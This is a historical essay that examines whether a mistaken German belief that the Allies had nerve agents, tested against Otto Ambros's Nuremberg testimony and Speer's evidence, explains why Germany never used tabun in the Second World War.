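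Flyorov had helped to discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside cause, and he had expected American physicists to take an interest. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's history blog, relays the claim that the lack of any American response helped to convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. The blog also offers another explanation, that Stalin's pact with Hitler in August 1939 gave Americans a good reason not to answer a Soviet paper. The missing reply was therefore weak evidence. Western physicists' silence on the whole subject was much stronger evidence, because the pact could not explain why they had stopped publishing their own work.

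Flyorov noticed that a single subject, fission, had vanished from journals that were still being published. Fission had been one of the most exciting subjects in physics since its discovery at the end of 1938. War work on radar and other projects might have reduced the number of physics papers, but it was unlikely to remove one subject so completely. Insecticide research had many more uses, so there were more reasons to keep it secret. The Americans hid their work on DDT because it protected soldiers from typhus, and an army might also hide research that protected crops. If no weapon was involved, silence was therefore much less likely for fission than for insecticides.

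Flyorov also had a better starting point than the German experts. Physicists in several countries had read the same open papers on fission and could see that a bomb might be possible. But tabun had never been public, so a German expert had to suppose that someone abroad had made the same discovery, recognized its military value and hidden it, all without leaving any direct trace.

He also drew a more modest conclusion than the Germans did, inferring only that the Americans were working on a bomb, which in 1942 they were. If he had inferred that they already had one, he would have been wrong by about three years. The equivalent German conclusion would have been that the Allies were secretly studying poisonous organophosphorus compounds, which was true. Secrecy usually begins during research, so silence in the journals cannot show how far the scientists have got.

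The Soviet government had other sources that could help to settle that, so it didn't have to rely on one physicist's reading of the journals. It recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, when its intelligence services had confirmed that the West had a nuclear project. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II*, wartime documents that the Russian foreign intelligence service released in 1992 show that Soviet spies had obtained an extraordinary amount of detailed information. Flyorov's success is also a biased example, because people remember his letter for having been right. Scientists who saw a gap in the journals and guessed wrong had less reason to publicize it.

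German experts could have looked for comparable confirmation. They could have checked which other subjects had disappeared from American journals, and whether known specialists in phosphorus chemistry had stopped publishing while their colleagues continued. They could also have questioned captured Allied gas officers about a poison that shrinks the pupils, or searched captured medical kits for a treatment. They would have found no treatment in the kits, because the Allies had issued none for nerve agents. But that might not have changed many minds. Germany kept tabun secret from most of its own forces, and an expert who knew this could have attributed the lack of a treatment to similar secrecy.

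## What was Hitler told in May 1943?

The best evidence that this belief reached Hitler is the testimony of one man, Otto Ambros, who gave it as a defendant when an American military tribunal in Nuremberg tried him and other IG Farben directors in 1947 and 1948. He testified that at a meeting on 15 May 1943 Hitler claimed a German monopoly in tabun. Ambros said he replied that people abroad probably knew of it too, and that other countries could soon make more of it than Germany. Much of what later writers say about the meeting goes back to this testimony.

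### The conference at Hitler's headquarters

Ambros told the Nuernberg Military Tribunal that he had dealt with poison gas only as a technical specialist. He said he had been in charge of ethylene chemistry since 1934. Ethylene is an industrial gas that makers of mustard gas needed in large amounts. By 1943 he also directed Special Committee "C", a panel of industrialists that dealt with chemical weapons. He described it as one of hundreds of such subcommittees.

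Shortly before the meeting, the Armaments Ministry summoned Ambros to Berlin by telegram, and he flew on to Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, attended with Schieber, one of his senior officials, along with representatives of the General Staff and the heads of several industrial committees. Gas was the last item on the agenda and took an hour. Speer and Schieber described the military situation. Ambros then presented a table showing how much of each gas the General Staff wanted, how much the factories were making and how much was in stock.

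The table disappointed Hitler, because for most gases Germany had not met even half of the General Staff's requirements. He asked what the other side was doing. Ambros replied that countries with plenty of ethylene could perhaps make more mustard gas than Germany. Hitler accepted that countries with petroleum had this advantage, but said Germany had a special gas, tabun. "In this we have a monopoly in Germany," he said, according to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal record.

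Ambros testified that he contradicted Hitler at once. He said he had good reason to assume that people abroad also knew of tabun. He said that tabun had appeared in print as early as 1902, that sarin had a patent, and that patents mentioned these substances. On the next page of the record, reproduced by the history website PHDN, he said he was "convinced" that if Germany used these gases, other countries would very soon copy them and produce them in much larger quantities.

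On this account the meeting was about supplies, and Hitler did not ask whether he should use gas. Some retellings describe the meeting as a decision about using it. In HistoryNet's version, the topic was whether Germany should use gas on the advancing Allies after its defeat at Stalingrad, and Hitler left abruptly after hearing Ambros's answer. Neither detail is in the testimony. When Ambros's lawyer interrupted to ask whether Hitler had seemed to want to use gas, Ambros said that Hitler had not, but that some of the people around him had. If that is right, Ambros did not talk Hitler out of using gas, because Hitler was not planning to.

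### Was tabun known abroad, or only easy to copy?

As far as anyone has shown, Ambros was wrong to think that people abroad already knew of tabun. Old papers and patents were weak evidence that they did, because foreign chemists could read them without recognizing a weapon.

His testimony also does not support the DDT story. He based his argument on what chemists had published and did not mention missing papers to the court.

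His claim that the Allies could copy tabun after a German attack was much better, and it didn't depend on what they had in May 1943. They would have had casualties and probably an unexploded shell to examine, and British chemists already had DFP. According to Boczkowski and colleagues, British chemists had also made fluorotabun, a close relative of tabun, in 1942.

Ambros was probably right about quantity as well. The United States made so much more poison gas than Germany that an American nerve agent industry could well have overtaken the German one. His claim that this would happen "very shortly" is more doubtful, because even with a captured sample the Allies would probably have needed at least a year. During that time only Germany would have had nerve agents, though the Allies could have responded immediately with mustard gas and phosgene.

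Ambros seems to have been surer that others could copy tabun than that they already knew about it. By his own account, he only "assumed" that it was known abroad but was "convinced" that others could imitate it. The difference matters for explaining German restraint, because a leader who held back in the belief that the Allies had tabun was mistaken, while one who expected them to copy it soon was making a reasonable forecast about what they were capable of. Better intelligence about Allied arsenals would not have changed that forecast. Ambros gave Hitler both reasons in the same answer, and his testimony does not record which, if either, made an impression.

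### More tabun, and a second approach in 1944

Ambros's answer did not turn those at the meeting against tabun. After a court recess, his lawyer asked whether anything else important had happened at the conference. Ambros said that they had also discussed an Army High Command proposal to expand tabun production. He said the proposal was to go ahead but was withdrawn a few months later, and he did not say who withdrew it or why.

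The expansion is compatible with Ambros's account of what he told Hitler. A government that thinks its enemies have a weapon, or will soon have it, may want more of that weapon to retaliate in kind. But the plan makes it harder to believe that Hitler left thinking tabun was useless. It also suggests a simpler reason why Germany did not start a gas war in May 1943, which is that the General Staff thought it had far too little gas.

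According to Ambros, Speer sent for him in August 1944 because the people who wanted gas warfare had raised the idea again. Ambros told Speer that the situation was exactly the same and that, as a technical expert, he took the same position as before. Speer agreed, Ambros said, "and so it was again possible to prevent the use of this terrible weapon".

The situation was hardly the same. Germany had been making tabun for another fifteen months, and the Allies were advancing through France. The word "again" is also odd, because it implies that Ambros had helped prevent the use of gas in May 1943, when he had just testified that Hitler did not want to use it then. Perhaps he meant that he had denied an argument to the men around Hitler who did want to use it. He may also have been exaggerating his role.

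A letter in the Mazal Library's copy of the trial record complicates the story that Speer and Ambros resisted gas warfare together. Speer wrote it to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, on 26 July 1944, only weeks before the supposed resistance. He praised Ambros as IG Farben's best qualified chemist and refused to let the SS take over production at Falkenhagen, the site of the unfinished sarin plant, partly because the site had "an important installation for chemical warfare agents". Speer may simply have been protecting his ministry from Himmler, or keeping the gas away from the SS.

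### How reliable was Ambros?

Ambros had good reason to make himself look humane. He faced grave charges, and the tribunal later sentenced him to eight years in prison over IG Farben's use of slave labour. His own lawyer was questioning him, and some of the questions were leading. The lawyer asked "for absolute clarity" whether his point of view had been objective, and Ambros said yes.

Ambros may not have known first-hand who advocated using gas. When asked, he named Robert Ley (the head of the Nazi labour organisation), Joseph Goebbels (the propaganda minister) and Martin Bormann (Hitler's secretary), but added that he did not know any of them and had never spoken to them. Speer had named the same three men in the same courthouse in June 1946, and newspapers around the world reported his evidence on gas. Grey River Argus' *War Crime Trials* (1946), a short item in a New Zealand paper, reports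 that Goebbels and Ley urged the use of the new gases. Ambros could have heard the names from Speer in August 1944, but he or his lawyer could just as easily have read them later.

Other features of the testimony count in its favour. Ambros gave an exact date and named men who could have contradicted him, including Speer, who was alive in prison, so inventing the whole meeting would have been risky. He also volunteered the planned expansion, which did not help his defence. And he claimed less than he might have. When his lawyer asked whether he had told the advocates of gas that he was against it, he answered only that he had never met them. He never says in this evidence that he objected to gas on moral grounds.

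The meeting therefore very probably took place, and Ambros probably said something like what he reported. His exact words are less certain, because he was recalling them almost five years later. Minutes would be the best check. Speer's evidence in 1946 shows that minutes of some of his conferences with Hitler survived the war, but HistoryNet's retelling cites none for this meeting.

The judges of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal accepted at least part of the story. They wrote in their published judgment that Ambros "may be credited with having participated in dissuading Hitler" from using poison gas. The remark appears in a passage on IG Farben's preparations for chemical warfare, which also states that the firm was responsible for over 75 percent of the capacity of planned gas plants in September 1939 and an estimated 90 percent by December 1942. The judges cited documents for those figures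 but none for the remark about Ambros. They were probably relying on his testimony, so their remark is not separate evidence for it. It also goes further than his testimony, because "dissuading" implies that Hitler wanted to use gas.

Not every historian gives the conference much weight. In a 2015 interview with the German chemistry magazine Nachrichten aus der Chemie, Florian Schmaltz attributed German restraint to Allied air superiority and the lack of protection for German cities, and did not mention Ambros.

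### What Speer said

Speer is the obvious witness to compare with Ambros. He testified about gas in June 1946, while on trial with other leading Nazis before an international tribunal. The American prosecutor, Robert Jackson, asked him about tabun and sarin in some detail, according to the transcript in Famous Trials' *Cross-Examination of Albert Speer*. In these answers Speer did not mention Ambros or the May 1943 conference, or suggest that the Allies had nerve agents.

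Speer said that associates of Ley and Goebbels had told him in the autumn of 1944 that the two men were discussing the new gases. The army thought using them would be insane, because Allied aircraft would retaliate against German cities. Speer said he also opposed their use because, with the war lost, he did not want Germany to commit international crimes for which others could later blame its people. He had written to Hitler in October 1944 asking to stop gas production. When Hitler refused, Speer cut off the factories' supply of chemicals.

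He came closest to discussing Allied nerve agents in a general remark. In the Nuremberg Trials Project's version, *Transcript for IMT* (1946), he says that both sides researched every chemical weapon they could think of because neither knew which side would use them first. This suggests that he took secret Allied research for granted, but he does not say that he believed the Allies had tabun.

Speer is a poor witness on technical matters. He told Jackson that about three factories had been making the new gases at full speed until November 1944, but the sarin plant was never finished and Dyhernfurth ran far below capacity. He described the gas as a solid that an explosion turned into vapour, but tabun and sarin are liquids. He also said that no gas mask protected against it, which contradicts what Germany's chief chemical officer told the Allies in 1945.

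He also had his own reputation to protect. The day before the cross-examination, he had told the court about a plan to kill Hitler with gas. According to the Nuremberg Trials Project, he asked his head of munitions in February 1945 for the new poison gas, meaning to put it into the ventilation of Hitler's bunker. But the gas needed an explosion to work, which would have torn the thin metal ducts. He then considered an ordinary gas, but found that Hitler had ordered a four-metre chimney built around the air intake.

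Speer (1970) later gave a fuller account of the autumn of 1944 in *Inside the Third Reich*. He says that Ley, who had trained as a chemist, urged him over strong wine to persuade Hitler that it was time to use the new gas, and that he kept silent. He also says that Goebbels questioned some of his associates in the chemical industry about tabun and then pressed Hitler to use it. If Ambros told the truth about never speaking to Goebbels, he was not one of those associates.

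Speer writes that Hitler "had always rejected gas warfare", which agrees with Ambros's impression in 1943. But at a military conference that autumn, Hitler hinted that gas might stop the Soviet advance. He speculated that Britain and the United States would accept its use in the east because they too wanted the Russians stopped. No one else there supported him, and he did not raise it again. If Speer remembered this correctly, Hitler was no longer firmly against gas, and his concern was how the Western Allies would react. Speer does not mention anyone bringing up Soviet or Western nerve agents.

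In his memoirs, Speer says that he sent the October letter to Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the armed forces high command, and gives its exact date and file number, so the claim can be checked. In court in 1946, he had said that he wrote to Hitler. He may have written to both, or he may have misremembered in court.

Later writers have credited Speer's memoirs with Ambros's story. HistoryNet cites the memoirs as the source for its account of the conference, but the words it quotes, including the remark about a monopoly and the reference to 1902, match Ambros's testimony almost exactly. Speer's passage on tabun contains neither the conference nor the quotations. A reader who finds the exchange attributed to Speer in one book and to Ambros in another could easily conclude that each man confirmed the other. HistoryNet's quotation also stops just before the sounder half of Ambros's argument, his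 claim that other countries could copy tabun.

### Did Ambros mislead Hitler on purpose?

Frank Dinan, a chemistry professor at Canisius College, argued that Ambros knew he was telling Hitler something false. HistoryNet reported his argument in 2011, before his book on the subject came out. Dinan searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no mention of tabun, although Ambros had said that it appeared in print in 1902. He also pointed out that the patent on tabun was secret. As a member of IG Farben's board, Ambros must have known this, and therefore that foreign chemists could not have read it. Dinan believes that Speer brought Ambros to the meeting to help him persuade Hitler not to use tabun.

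The Daily Mail's *Did Nazi scientist save Britain from Hitler's deadly gas* suggested that Ambros might be one of the greatest unsung heroes of the twentieth century. It also called him a scientist close to Hitler, but Ambros testified that he never spoke to Hitler again after their May 1943 meeting.

Dinan's literature search shows that Ambros was wrong about 1902, but not that he was lying. Michaelis's 1903 article, about 130 pages long, was very like the publication he described and included Schall's close relative of tabun. A search for tabun itself would not count this article, because the compound is different. But a German chemist who knew about tabun could have come across it and told colleagues that the substance, or something very like it, had been in print for forty years. Ambros, who worked in another branch of chemistry, could then have repeated this carelessly and got the year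 wrong by one. This is only a possible explanation, because no document shows that he had heard of the article.

The secret patent is harder to explain away. A patent is evidence that foreigners know about a compound only if they can read it, and the director of a committee on chemical weapons should have known that the army had made the tabun patents secret. Still, Ambros may have been confused. IG Farben had open foreign patents on Schrader's early insecticide, which belonged to the same family of compounds, and it had a commercial interest in patenting such products. Schmaltz's *Kampfstoff-Forschung im Nationalsozialismus* has a section on the conflicting interests of the army and industry in patenting tabun. Someone who had followed the matter from a distance could have known that patents existed without knowing what they disclosed. If Ambros knew that the tabun patents were secret, he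 misled Hitler about them, whatever he believed about the Allies.

The best argument against Dinan is that Ambros never claimed to have deceived Hitler. In 1948 it would have helped him to say he had lied to keep Germany from using nerve gas. Speer had already told a Nuremberg court that he had sabotaged gas production and planned to kill Hitler, so such a claim would not have been outlandish. Instead, Ambros insisted he had spoken objectively, and he presented his statement about tabun as something he believed.

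The same argument applies to Speer. If he had arranged for Ambros to deceive Hitler in 1943, it is strange that he did not say so in 1946, when he was telling the court everything he had done against gas warfare. He did have one reason to keep quiet, since the story would have placed him at a meeting about gas supplies a year and a half before the events he described. But the telegram summoning Ambros can be explained without a conspiracy, because a ministry preparing a report on gas would naturally send for the director of the committee on gas.

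Speer's memoirs show that he was willing to influence decisions about gas by exaggerating a technical problem. He writes that in October 1944 he told Keitel that Germany had run out of two chemicals needed to make poison gas. His own footnote shows that factories were still making one at about half the 1943 rate and the other at about a quarter. This makes Dinan's idea somewhat more plausible, though it concerns a different man's conduct seventeen months later.

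Ambros may have done something similar without inventing anything. If he did not want a gas war, and thought it likely that foreign chemists had found tabun or could easily do so, he could have picked out the facts that supported this view and stated them more firmly than they deserved. That would fit both the errors in what he said and his refusal to take credit for lying. It seems more likely than deliberate deception, but we cannot establish what he privately believed from the testimony of one witness with a stake in the matter.

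If other German experts thought the same, Ambros had no need to make anything up. The reports about the Kazan school and captured gas masks suggest that they did, though they name none. The amateur history page *Poison Gas in World War II*, which repeats Tucker's claim about German intelligence, adds that Hitler and the High Command did not know they were ahead. This conflicts with Ambros's testimony, in which Hitler was sure of a German lead until Ambros questioned it. If German intelligence had already concluded that the Allies had nerve agents, either nobody had told Hitler by 15 May 1943 or he had not believed it.

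## Did the mistaken belief keep Germany from using nerve agents?

The mistaken belief alone probably did not keep Germany from using nerve agents. Germany also left unused tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas and other older agents, which it knew the Allies had too. Whatever stopped it from using those would very likely have stopped it from using the nerve agent tabun as well. The belief in Allied nerve agents adds to the explanation only if German leaders would otherwise have treated tabun differently from the rest of their gas.

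Writers who credit the belief with restraining Germany differ on how much it mattered. The strongest claim is that Germany would have used tabun if Hitler had known the Allies had no nerve agents. The reviewer in The Times in 1982 and the Daily Mail, in its version of Dinan's theory, both came close to saying this. HistoryNet suggests that the May 1943 conference may have changed the course of the war. A more cautious claim is that the belief reinforced a restraint that had other causes. It is also possible that the belief changed nobody's mind and only gave another argument to advisers who already opposed gas.

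To show that Germany would have used nerve agents without its mistaken belief, one would have to find a time when it had enough tabun, a good reason to use it, and nothing else preventing it from doing so.

### What the timing shows

Until 1942 Germany had little reason to use gas of any kind. Its victories in Poland and France depended on surprise and speed, and it would have lost both by using gas. SIPRI takes much of its explanation from General Ochsner's 1948 review of German gas warfare. Attackers would have had to coordinate with the units on either side before using gas, and their own tanks might then have had to cross contaminated ground. Gas shells and protective gear would have taken up space in the supply columns. The enemy could have retaliated with mustard gas on the routes the tanks needed. The army also did not have enough protective equipment for its own men.

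Ochsner gave similar reasons for the invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and the offensive of summer 1942. The railways were poor, few roads suited motor transport, and the front was far from Germany. He thought gas would have strained the supply service to breaking point. Ochsner had commanded the chemical troops and may have wanted to make German policy look sensible, but he was not writing for the public, and his reasons fit how the army fought. Pitschmann (2014), in *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons*, also concludes that Germany did not need gas while its fast offensives were succeeding.

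The table shows these reasons alongside the growth of the tabun stock. The tonnages apply Dyhernfurth's average production rate to the whole period, so the early figures are probably too high.

| Period | Tabun made so far | Reason to use gas | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1939 to March 1942 | Almost none | Weak, because fast offensives were succeeding | Loss of speed, lack of protective equipment |
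| April 1942 to mid-1943 | Up to about 5,000 tons | Growing, especially after the defeat at Stalingrad | Difficult supply, too little gas |
| Mid-1943 to May 1944 | About 5,000 to 9,000 tons | Stronger, as the army retreated | Allied bombers, poorly protected cities |
| June 1944 to May 1945 | Up to about 12,000 tons | Strongest | Allied bombers, failing transport, shortages |

The belief was most likely to have affected Germany's decision between Stalingrad and mid-1943, when Germany was losing ground and had some tabun. SIPRI judges that Germany was also better placed than the Western Allies to attack cities with gas from the air until about mid-1943. Ambros spoke to Hitler near the end of this period.

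Even then, the supply of gas was a serious obstacle. The Germans estimated that 25,000 tons of mustard gas would last about five months if they were only retaliating, so 5,000 tons would last about one month. Tabun is more potent than mustard gas and would have gone further, but a country starting a gas war needs more gas than one answering an attack. American planners preparing to invade Japan estimated that first use would require four times as much gas as retaliation. The shortfall in Ambros's table was therefore a good reason for Hitler to wait, whether or not the Allies had nerve agents.

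German expectations changed at about the same time. The staff whom Mills questioned said that gas warfare had seemed improbable before 1943, but that as Allied air superiority grew that year, they came to see a real danger that the Allies would start it. The army's gas section took on more people and put more of its effort into protection. The air war is a much better explanation for this than new German intelligence about Allied nerve agents, which no account mentions for 1943.

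### Allied bombers and unprotected cities

Most of the German witnesses who explained Germany's restraint after 1943 said the reason was that the Allies could drop gas on German cities and Germany could not do the same to theirs. Churchill declared in May 1942 that if Germany gassed the Soviet Union, Britain would spread gas "far and wide" over military targets in Germany. *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas During WWII* (Pruitt, 2017) quotes a private memo of February 1943 in which he wrote of "drenching the German cities". Roosevelt promised in June 1943 that any Axis use of gas would bring the fullest possible retaliation against munition centres, ports and other military objectives.

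Neither threat required nerve agents. Mustard gas and phosgene would have been terrible enough for people without masks, and millions of Germans had none. By the end of 1942 the authorities had distributed only 28 million "people's gas masks". They sped up production, but 25 million Germans were still unprotected in 1945. Germany had instead spent heavily on air-raid shelters, at least 200 dollars a head, and had given no special priority to gas protection. Britain had made enough masks for its whole population.

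The Allies also planned to answer any German use of gas against the Normandy landings with two raids within 48 hours, each by 400 bombers carrying only gas. There is no sign that German leaders knew of this plan. But they knew how many bombers the Allies could send, because those bombers were already bombing German cities, and SIPRI notes that the Germans overestimated how much gas the Allies had.

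Speer's evidence at Nuremberg and Schmaltz's explanation of German restraint agree with this. *Chemical weapons and deterrence* (Moon, 1984) treats the war as a test of deterrence with such weapons. In a 2017 article excerpted in Hot Air's *Riddle of why Hitler didn't use sarin gas remains unsolved* (2017), the weapons expert Raymond Zilinskas still called the question "a real mystery". The toxicologist David Moore, quoted in the same article, thought Hitler expected retaliation, "if not in kind". If Moore is right, Hitler could have held back even if he knew that only Germany had nerve agents.

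Ochsner describes a case in which the army wanted to use gas but decided against it. Soviet partisans were attacking German supply lines from tunnels, caves and bunkers, and some Germans suggested gassing them. Ochsner thought it would have worked and saved German lives. But it would also have given Germany's enemies an excuse to use gas on every front, and perhaps against Germany itself, at a time when their growing air power would have kept Germany from retaliating. If the Soviet account of the gassing near Kerch is true, German troops had done much the same thing in May 1942, before the Allies had won control of the air.

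Despite its fear of retaliation, Germany was still willing to use gas in some circumstances. In October 1943 British bombers set off a firestorm in Kassel, and many of the dead had turned such strange colours that officials at first suspected poison gas. According to an account that SIPRI relays, Germany began to prepare a gas attack in reply, and stopped only when post-mortems showed that no gas had been used. Göring told interrogators after the war that if the Americans had used gas against Japan, Germany would have used it against England.

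Although the Kassel story is second-hand and Göring was describing something that never happened, both cast some doubt on the idea that belief in Allied nerve agents was paralysing. The German authorities avoided starting a gas war, but five months after Ambros warned Hitler, they were apparently still ready to fight one if they thought the other side had begun it.

### Did the German army ever want gas?

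Frederic Brown thought fear of retaliation mattered less than armies' failure to make gas a normal weapon. In his 1968 study, he called gas "too technologically demanding and psychologically disquieting" for soldiers to adopt. Its effects depended on the weather, it complicated every plan, and many officers thought it dishonourable. They left it to specialists and prepared for it mainly because they expected the enemy to use it.

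Brown wrote about American policy, but there is German evidence for the same attitude. A civilian expert who had worked closely with the wartime gas programme wrote that, with few exceptions, German generals took no interest in gas. He thought this was because they did not understand it and had not tried to, rather than because they doubted that it would work.

Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) compares gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities, which governments had also hoped to limit before the war. Only the limit on gas held. Fear of retaliation alone does not explain the difference, since Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities even though both could expect retaliation. Legro attributed the difference to organisational culture, meaning a service's settled ideas about how it ought to fight. Bombing fitted British airmen's idea of what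 an air force was for, while gas did not fit either army's idea of war.

This helps explain why Germany did not look harder for ways to use tabun, but it explains less well why Germany made so much gas. The army asked for more than twice as much as the factories could supply, which it would hardly have done if it had no interest in gas. Rolf-Dieter Müller's work on German preparations for chemical warfare covers 1919 to 1945, and Günther Gellermann's book *Der Krieg, der nicht stattfand* (1986) covers the German leadership's wartime deliberations over a gas war that never took place.

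Production figures suggest that Germany treated gas mostly as something to have ready in case the enemy used it. Over the whole war, German gas factories ran at only 10 to 12 per cent of capacity, according to SIPRI, because the policy was to have plants that could go to full output at short notice. Later, shortages of materials and shell casings also held back production. If so, the army did not need false intelligence about Allied nerve agents to keep it from attacking with gas, though such intelligence could have made it want a larger reserve.

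### The taboo and Hitler's own feelings

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Richard Price argued that people had come to regard gas, unlike explosives, as illegitimate, so a government needed a special reason to use it. Some wartime behaviour fits his argument well. Neither side used even irritant gases against enemy troops in France, although both had plenty. American forces were willing to throw irritant grenades at French civilians but not at German soldiers. Germany also kept its gas weapons inside its own borders so that no desperate field commander could use them without permission, even though this would have slowed its retaliation.

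Fear that a small incident would grow into a gas war would produce the same behaviour, so these examples don't prove that moral feeling caused it. Other evidence suggests that the taboo weakened under pressure. There is some evidence that Britain, expecting a German invasion in 1940, would have used mustard gas on its own beaches despite the Geneva Protocol. In an American poll of June 1945, 40 per cent of respondents favoured gassing the Japanese if it would reduce American casualties. SIPRI concludes that the legal ban had little direct effect on wartime decisions but had discouraged armies from adopting gas in the first place. If that is right, the taboo influenced decisions mainly by shaping the military attitudes that Brown and Legro describe.

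Accounts of the taboo in Germany often reduce it to Hitler's personal feelings. British mustard gas partly blinded him in Flanders on the night of 13 to 14 October 1918, and he was in hospital when he learned of Germany's surrender. Pitschmann lists this experience among the possible reasons for his restraint. German officers reportedly assumed before the war that he would not allow first use. SIPRI relays a report that he suppressed German research on biological weapons, which would fit a general dislike of such weapons.

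However, the evidence that this influenced his decisions is weak. Pruitt finds little or nothing solid to connect his injury with the decision not to use nerve agents, though her article carelessly describes the 12,000 tons of tabun as sarin. Hitler had no objection to murdering people with gas, and Speer says that in the autumn of 1944 Hitler speculated about using it against the Soviet army, which a man with a deep horror of gas might not have done. But Speer and Ambros both thought he was reluctant to start a gas war.

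Perhaps Hitler disliked gas but would have used it if he had seen a clear advantage. His belief that the Allies had nerve agents would then matter more, because it would affect how large the advantage seemed. Normandy is the best test of this, because the advantage of using gas was greatest there.

### What would the truth have changed in Normandy?

In June 1944 Germany had better military reasons to use gas than ever before. Troops crowded onto landing craft and beaches were an easy target, and gas lingering on the ground would have forced the Allies to ship decontamination crews and supplies across the Channel in place of fighting units. Ochsner thought a gas attack had good prospects and expected no technical difficulties. Bradley wrote that even a light sprinkling of persistent gas would have made the Americans lose their foothold on Omaha Beach. In 1946 the chief of the US Chemical Warfare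 Service estimated that heavy gas attacks might have delayed the invasion by six months.

These men were also thinking of older gases. Bradley feared mustard gas, which Germany had in large quantities. Germany's mistake about nerve agents cannot explain why it passed up what may have been its best chance to use an older gas, one it knew the Allies also had.

Germany also faced practical obstacles. Its gas weapons were still in Germany, and Allied bombing and the French resistance had disrupted its transport. Petrol was short, so the army relied increasingly on horses, but it lacked the rubber to make enough gas masks for them. According to a report of Göring's interrogation, German leaders worried a great deal about these horses. The army was also short of masks, protective clothing and decontaminants for its men. If the Allies had retaliated with gas on the battlefield, the German army would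 have found it harder to keep fighting than the Allied armies would.

SIPRI mentions reports that Germany issued orders to use gas in Normandy and then withdrew them for various reasons. It gives no details, so we can't tell from these reports whether the belief that the Allies had nerve agents was one of the reasons.

Even if Hitler had received reliable proof in the spring of 1944 that the Allies had no nerve agents, Allied bombers could still have dropped mustard gas and phosgene on Germany, where millions of people had no gas masks. The German army's horses would have been just as vulnerable to gas, and its gas weapons would have been just as far from the beaches.

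If Hitler had known that the Allies had no nerve agents, he could have hoped to gain more from a surprise attack. Allied troops had no treatment for tabun, and the Allies would probably have needed a year or more to reply with nerve agents of their own. Hitler was already inclined to gamble, so this might have tempted him.

The advantage would have been limited. Allied troops carried masks, and if Germany's chief chemical officer was right that British masks could protect against tabun, the troops would have suffered most in the first attacks, before they knew what was happening. Germany would then have had to turn that surprise into a victory, or at least a long delay, while Allied bombers gassed its cities.

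Hitler might have hoped that tabun would frighten the Allies into not retaliating, but that seems unlikely to have worked. When German flying bombs began to hit London in June 1944, some in Britain proposed using gas against the launch sites. General Eisenhower opposed the idea, and the Allies rejected it because it would have taken aircraft away from the invasion. Governments that had considered using gas in reply to ordinary explosives would have been under enormous pressure to use it after a tabun attack. Germany also lacked a good way to threaten London with nerve agents. Its bomber force was weak by then, and it had decided not to develop gas warheads for the V-1 flying bomb or the V-2 rocket.

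If Germany had known that the Allies had no nerve agents, a German gas attack in Normandy would probably have been somewhat more likely, but still unlikely. The main uncertainty is Hitler, who often ignored his generals, so what a sensible commander would have done is only limited evidence of what he would have done.

### The men who wanted to use tabun

By the autumn of 1944, Ley, Goebbels and Bormann, the party leaders who wanted to use gas, had begun to be less deterred by the threat to German cities because bombers were destroying them anyway. After the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, Goebbels demanded that Germany use nerve agents against the British, though it isn't clear how he meant to deliver them. The army's hold on gas had also weakened in the summer of 1944, when control of Germany's chemical weapons passed from Keitel to Karl Brandt, an SS general who had been Hitler's doctor.

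If the belief in Allied nerve agents had been the main reason Germany held back, it would probably have come up in these arguments. The people in the chemical industry whom Goebbels questioned about tabun may have told him that the Allies had it too, but he kept pressing for its use. In Speer's account, opponents of using it talked about Allied aircraft and German cities. Hitler's remark that the West might accept gas in the east was about whether Britain and the United States would retaliate, not what they would retaliate with.

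SIPRI describes the evidence that Hitler authorised the use of gas in the last months of the war as considerable but inconclusive, and notes that other writers think he kept refusing. If he did authorise it, neither the belief that the Allies had nerve agents nor the fear of retaliation restrained him at the end. Tabun would then have gone unused because officers did not carry out the order, or because the army could no longer move its shells to where it needed them.

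### What the belief probably added

The evidence directly supports only the most modest claim. By Ambros's account, Hitler did not want to use gas when Ambros advised him in May 1943, and Speer agreed with Ambros when the two spoke in August 1944. Ambros therefore gave an argument to people who did not need persuading, although it may have helped them in dealing with others.

The belief plausibly also added to restraint. SIPRI thinks that exaggerated ideas of the enemy's gas, including its potency, made both sides more afraid of retaliation. A commander who expected tabun to fall on Berlin had more to fear than one who expected mustard gas. The belief could also have removed a temptation to strike first, since Hitler had been boasting of a monopoly, which would have been a strong reason to do so. But nobody has produced a wartime document in which a German leader rejects nerve agents because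 the Allies have them. Ochsner does not mention Allied nerve agents in the passages SIPRI quotes on why Germany held back, and Speer did not mention them when the prosecutor asked him about tabun and sarin.

The claim that Germany would have used nerve agents without the mistaken belief has the least support. Germany had almost no tabun while it was winning, and by the time it had a large stock, the Allies' older gases were a real threat and enough to deter it. The belief might have made the difference for a few months in 1943, between those two periods. The only evidence for those months is Ambros's account, and he said that Hitler had not wanted to use gas anyway.

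The belief may also have made a gas war more dangerous. According to SIPRI, Germany mistakenly believed that its enemies already had tabun and sarin when it was struggling to build its own plants for them in 1940. SIPRI gives no source for this, and it is hard to reconcile with Hitler's confidence three years later that only Germany had tabun. Even without that belief, the army had sufficient reason to want tabun, which was a better weapon than its existing gases. But if fear of Allied nerve agents did speed up the work at Dyhernfurth, the belief credited with keeping Germany from using tabun also helped it produce 12,000 tons.

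## How can a weapon the rival does not have deter, and when does that fail?

Deterrence depends on what the attacker believes, so a weapon the rival does not have can deter as well as a real one while the belief lasts. Whether that belief changes the attacker's decision depends on what else the attacker has to fear. German leaders had to consider both the Allies' mustard gas and the nerve agents they wrongly believed the Allies had. A short calculation can separate the effects of the two.

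### The decision rule

Suppose a leader is considering first use of gas. Let G be what he expects to gain, M what he would lose if the enemy retaliated with ordinary gas, and N the larger amount he would lose if it retaliated with nerve agents. Let p be the chance, in his own estimate, that the enemy has nerve agents. If he expects the enemy to reply with the worst gas it has, first use pays only if:

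G > pN + (1 − p)M

The right-hand side is his expected loss. Solving for p gives the belief at which gain and loss are equal:

p* = (G − M) ÷ (N − M)

He attacks if p is below p* and holds back if it is above.

If G = 10, M = 6 and N = 30, then p* is 4 ÷ 24, or one in six. A leader who is certain that the enemy has only ordinary gas will attack, because he gains 10 and loses 6. A leader who sees a one in five chance of nerve agents expects to lose 10.8, which is more than he gains, so he holds back even though he thinks the enemy probably has none. If Hitler's position was anything like this, a modest suspicion that the Allies had tabun would have been enough to deter him.

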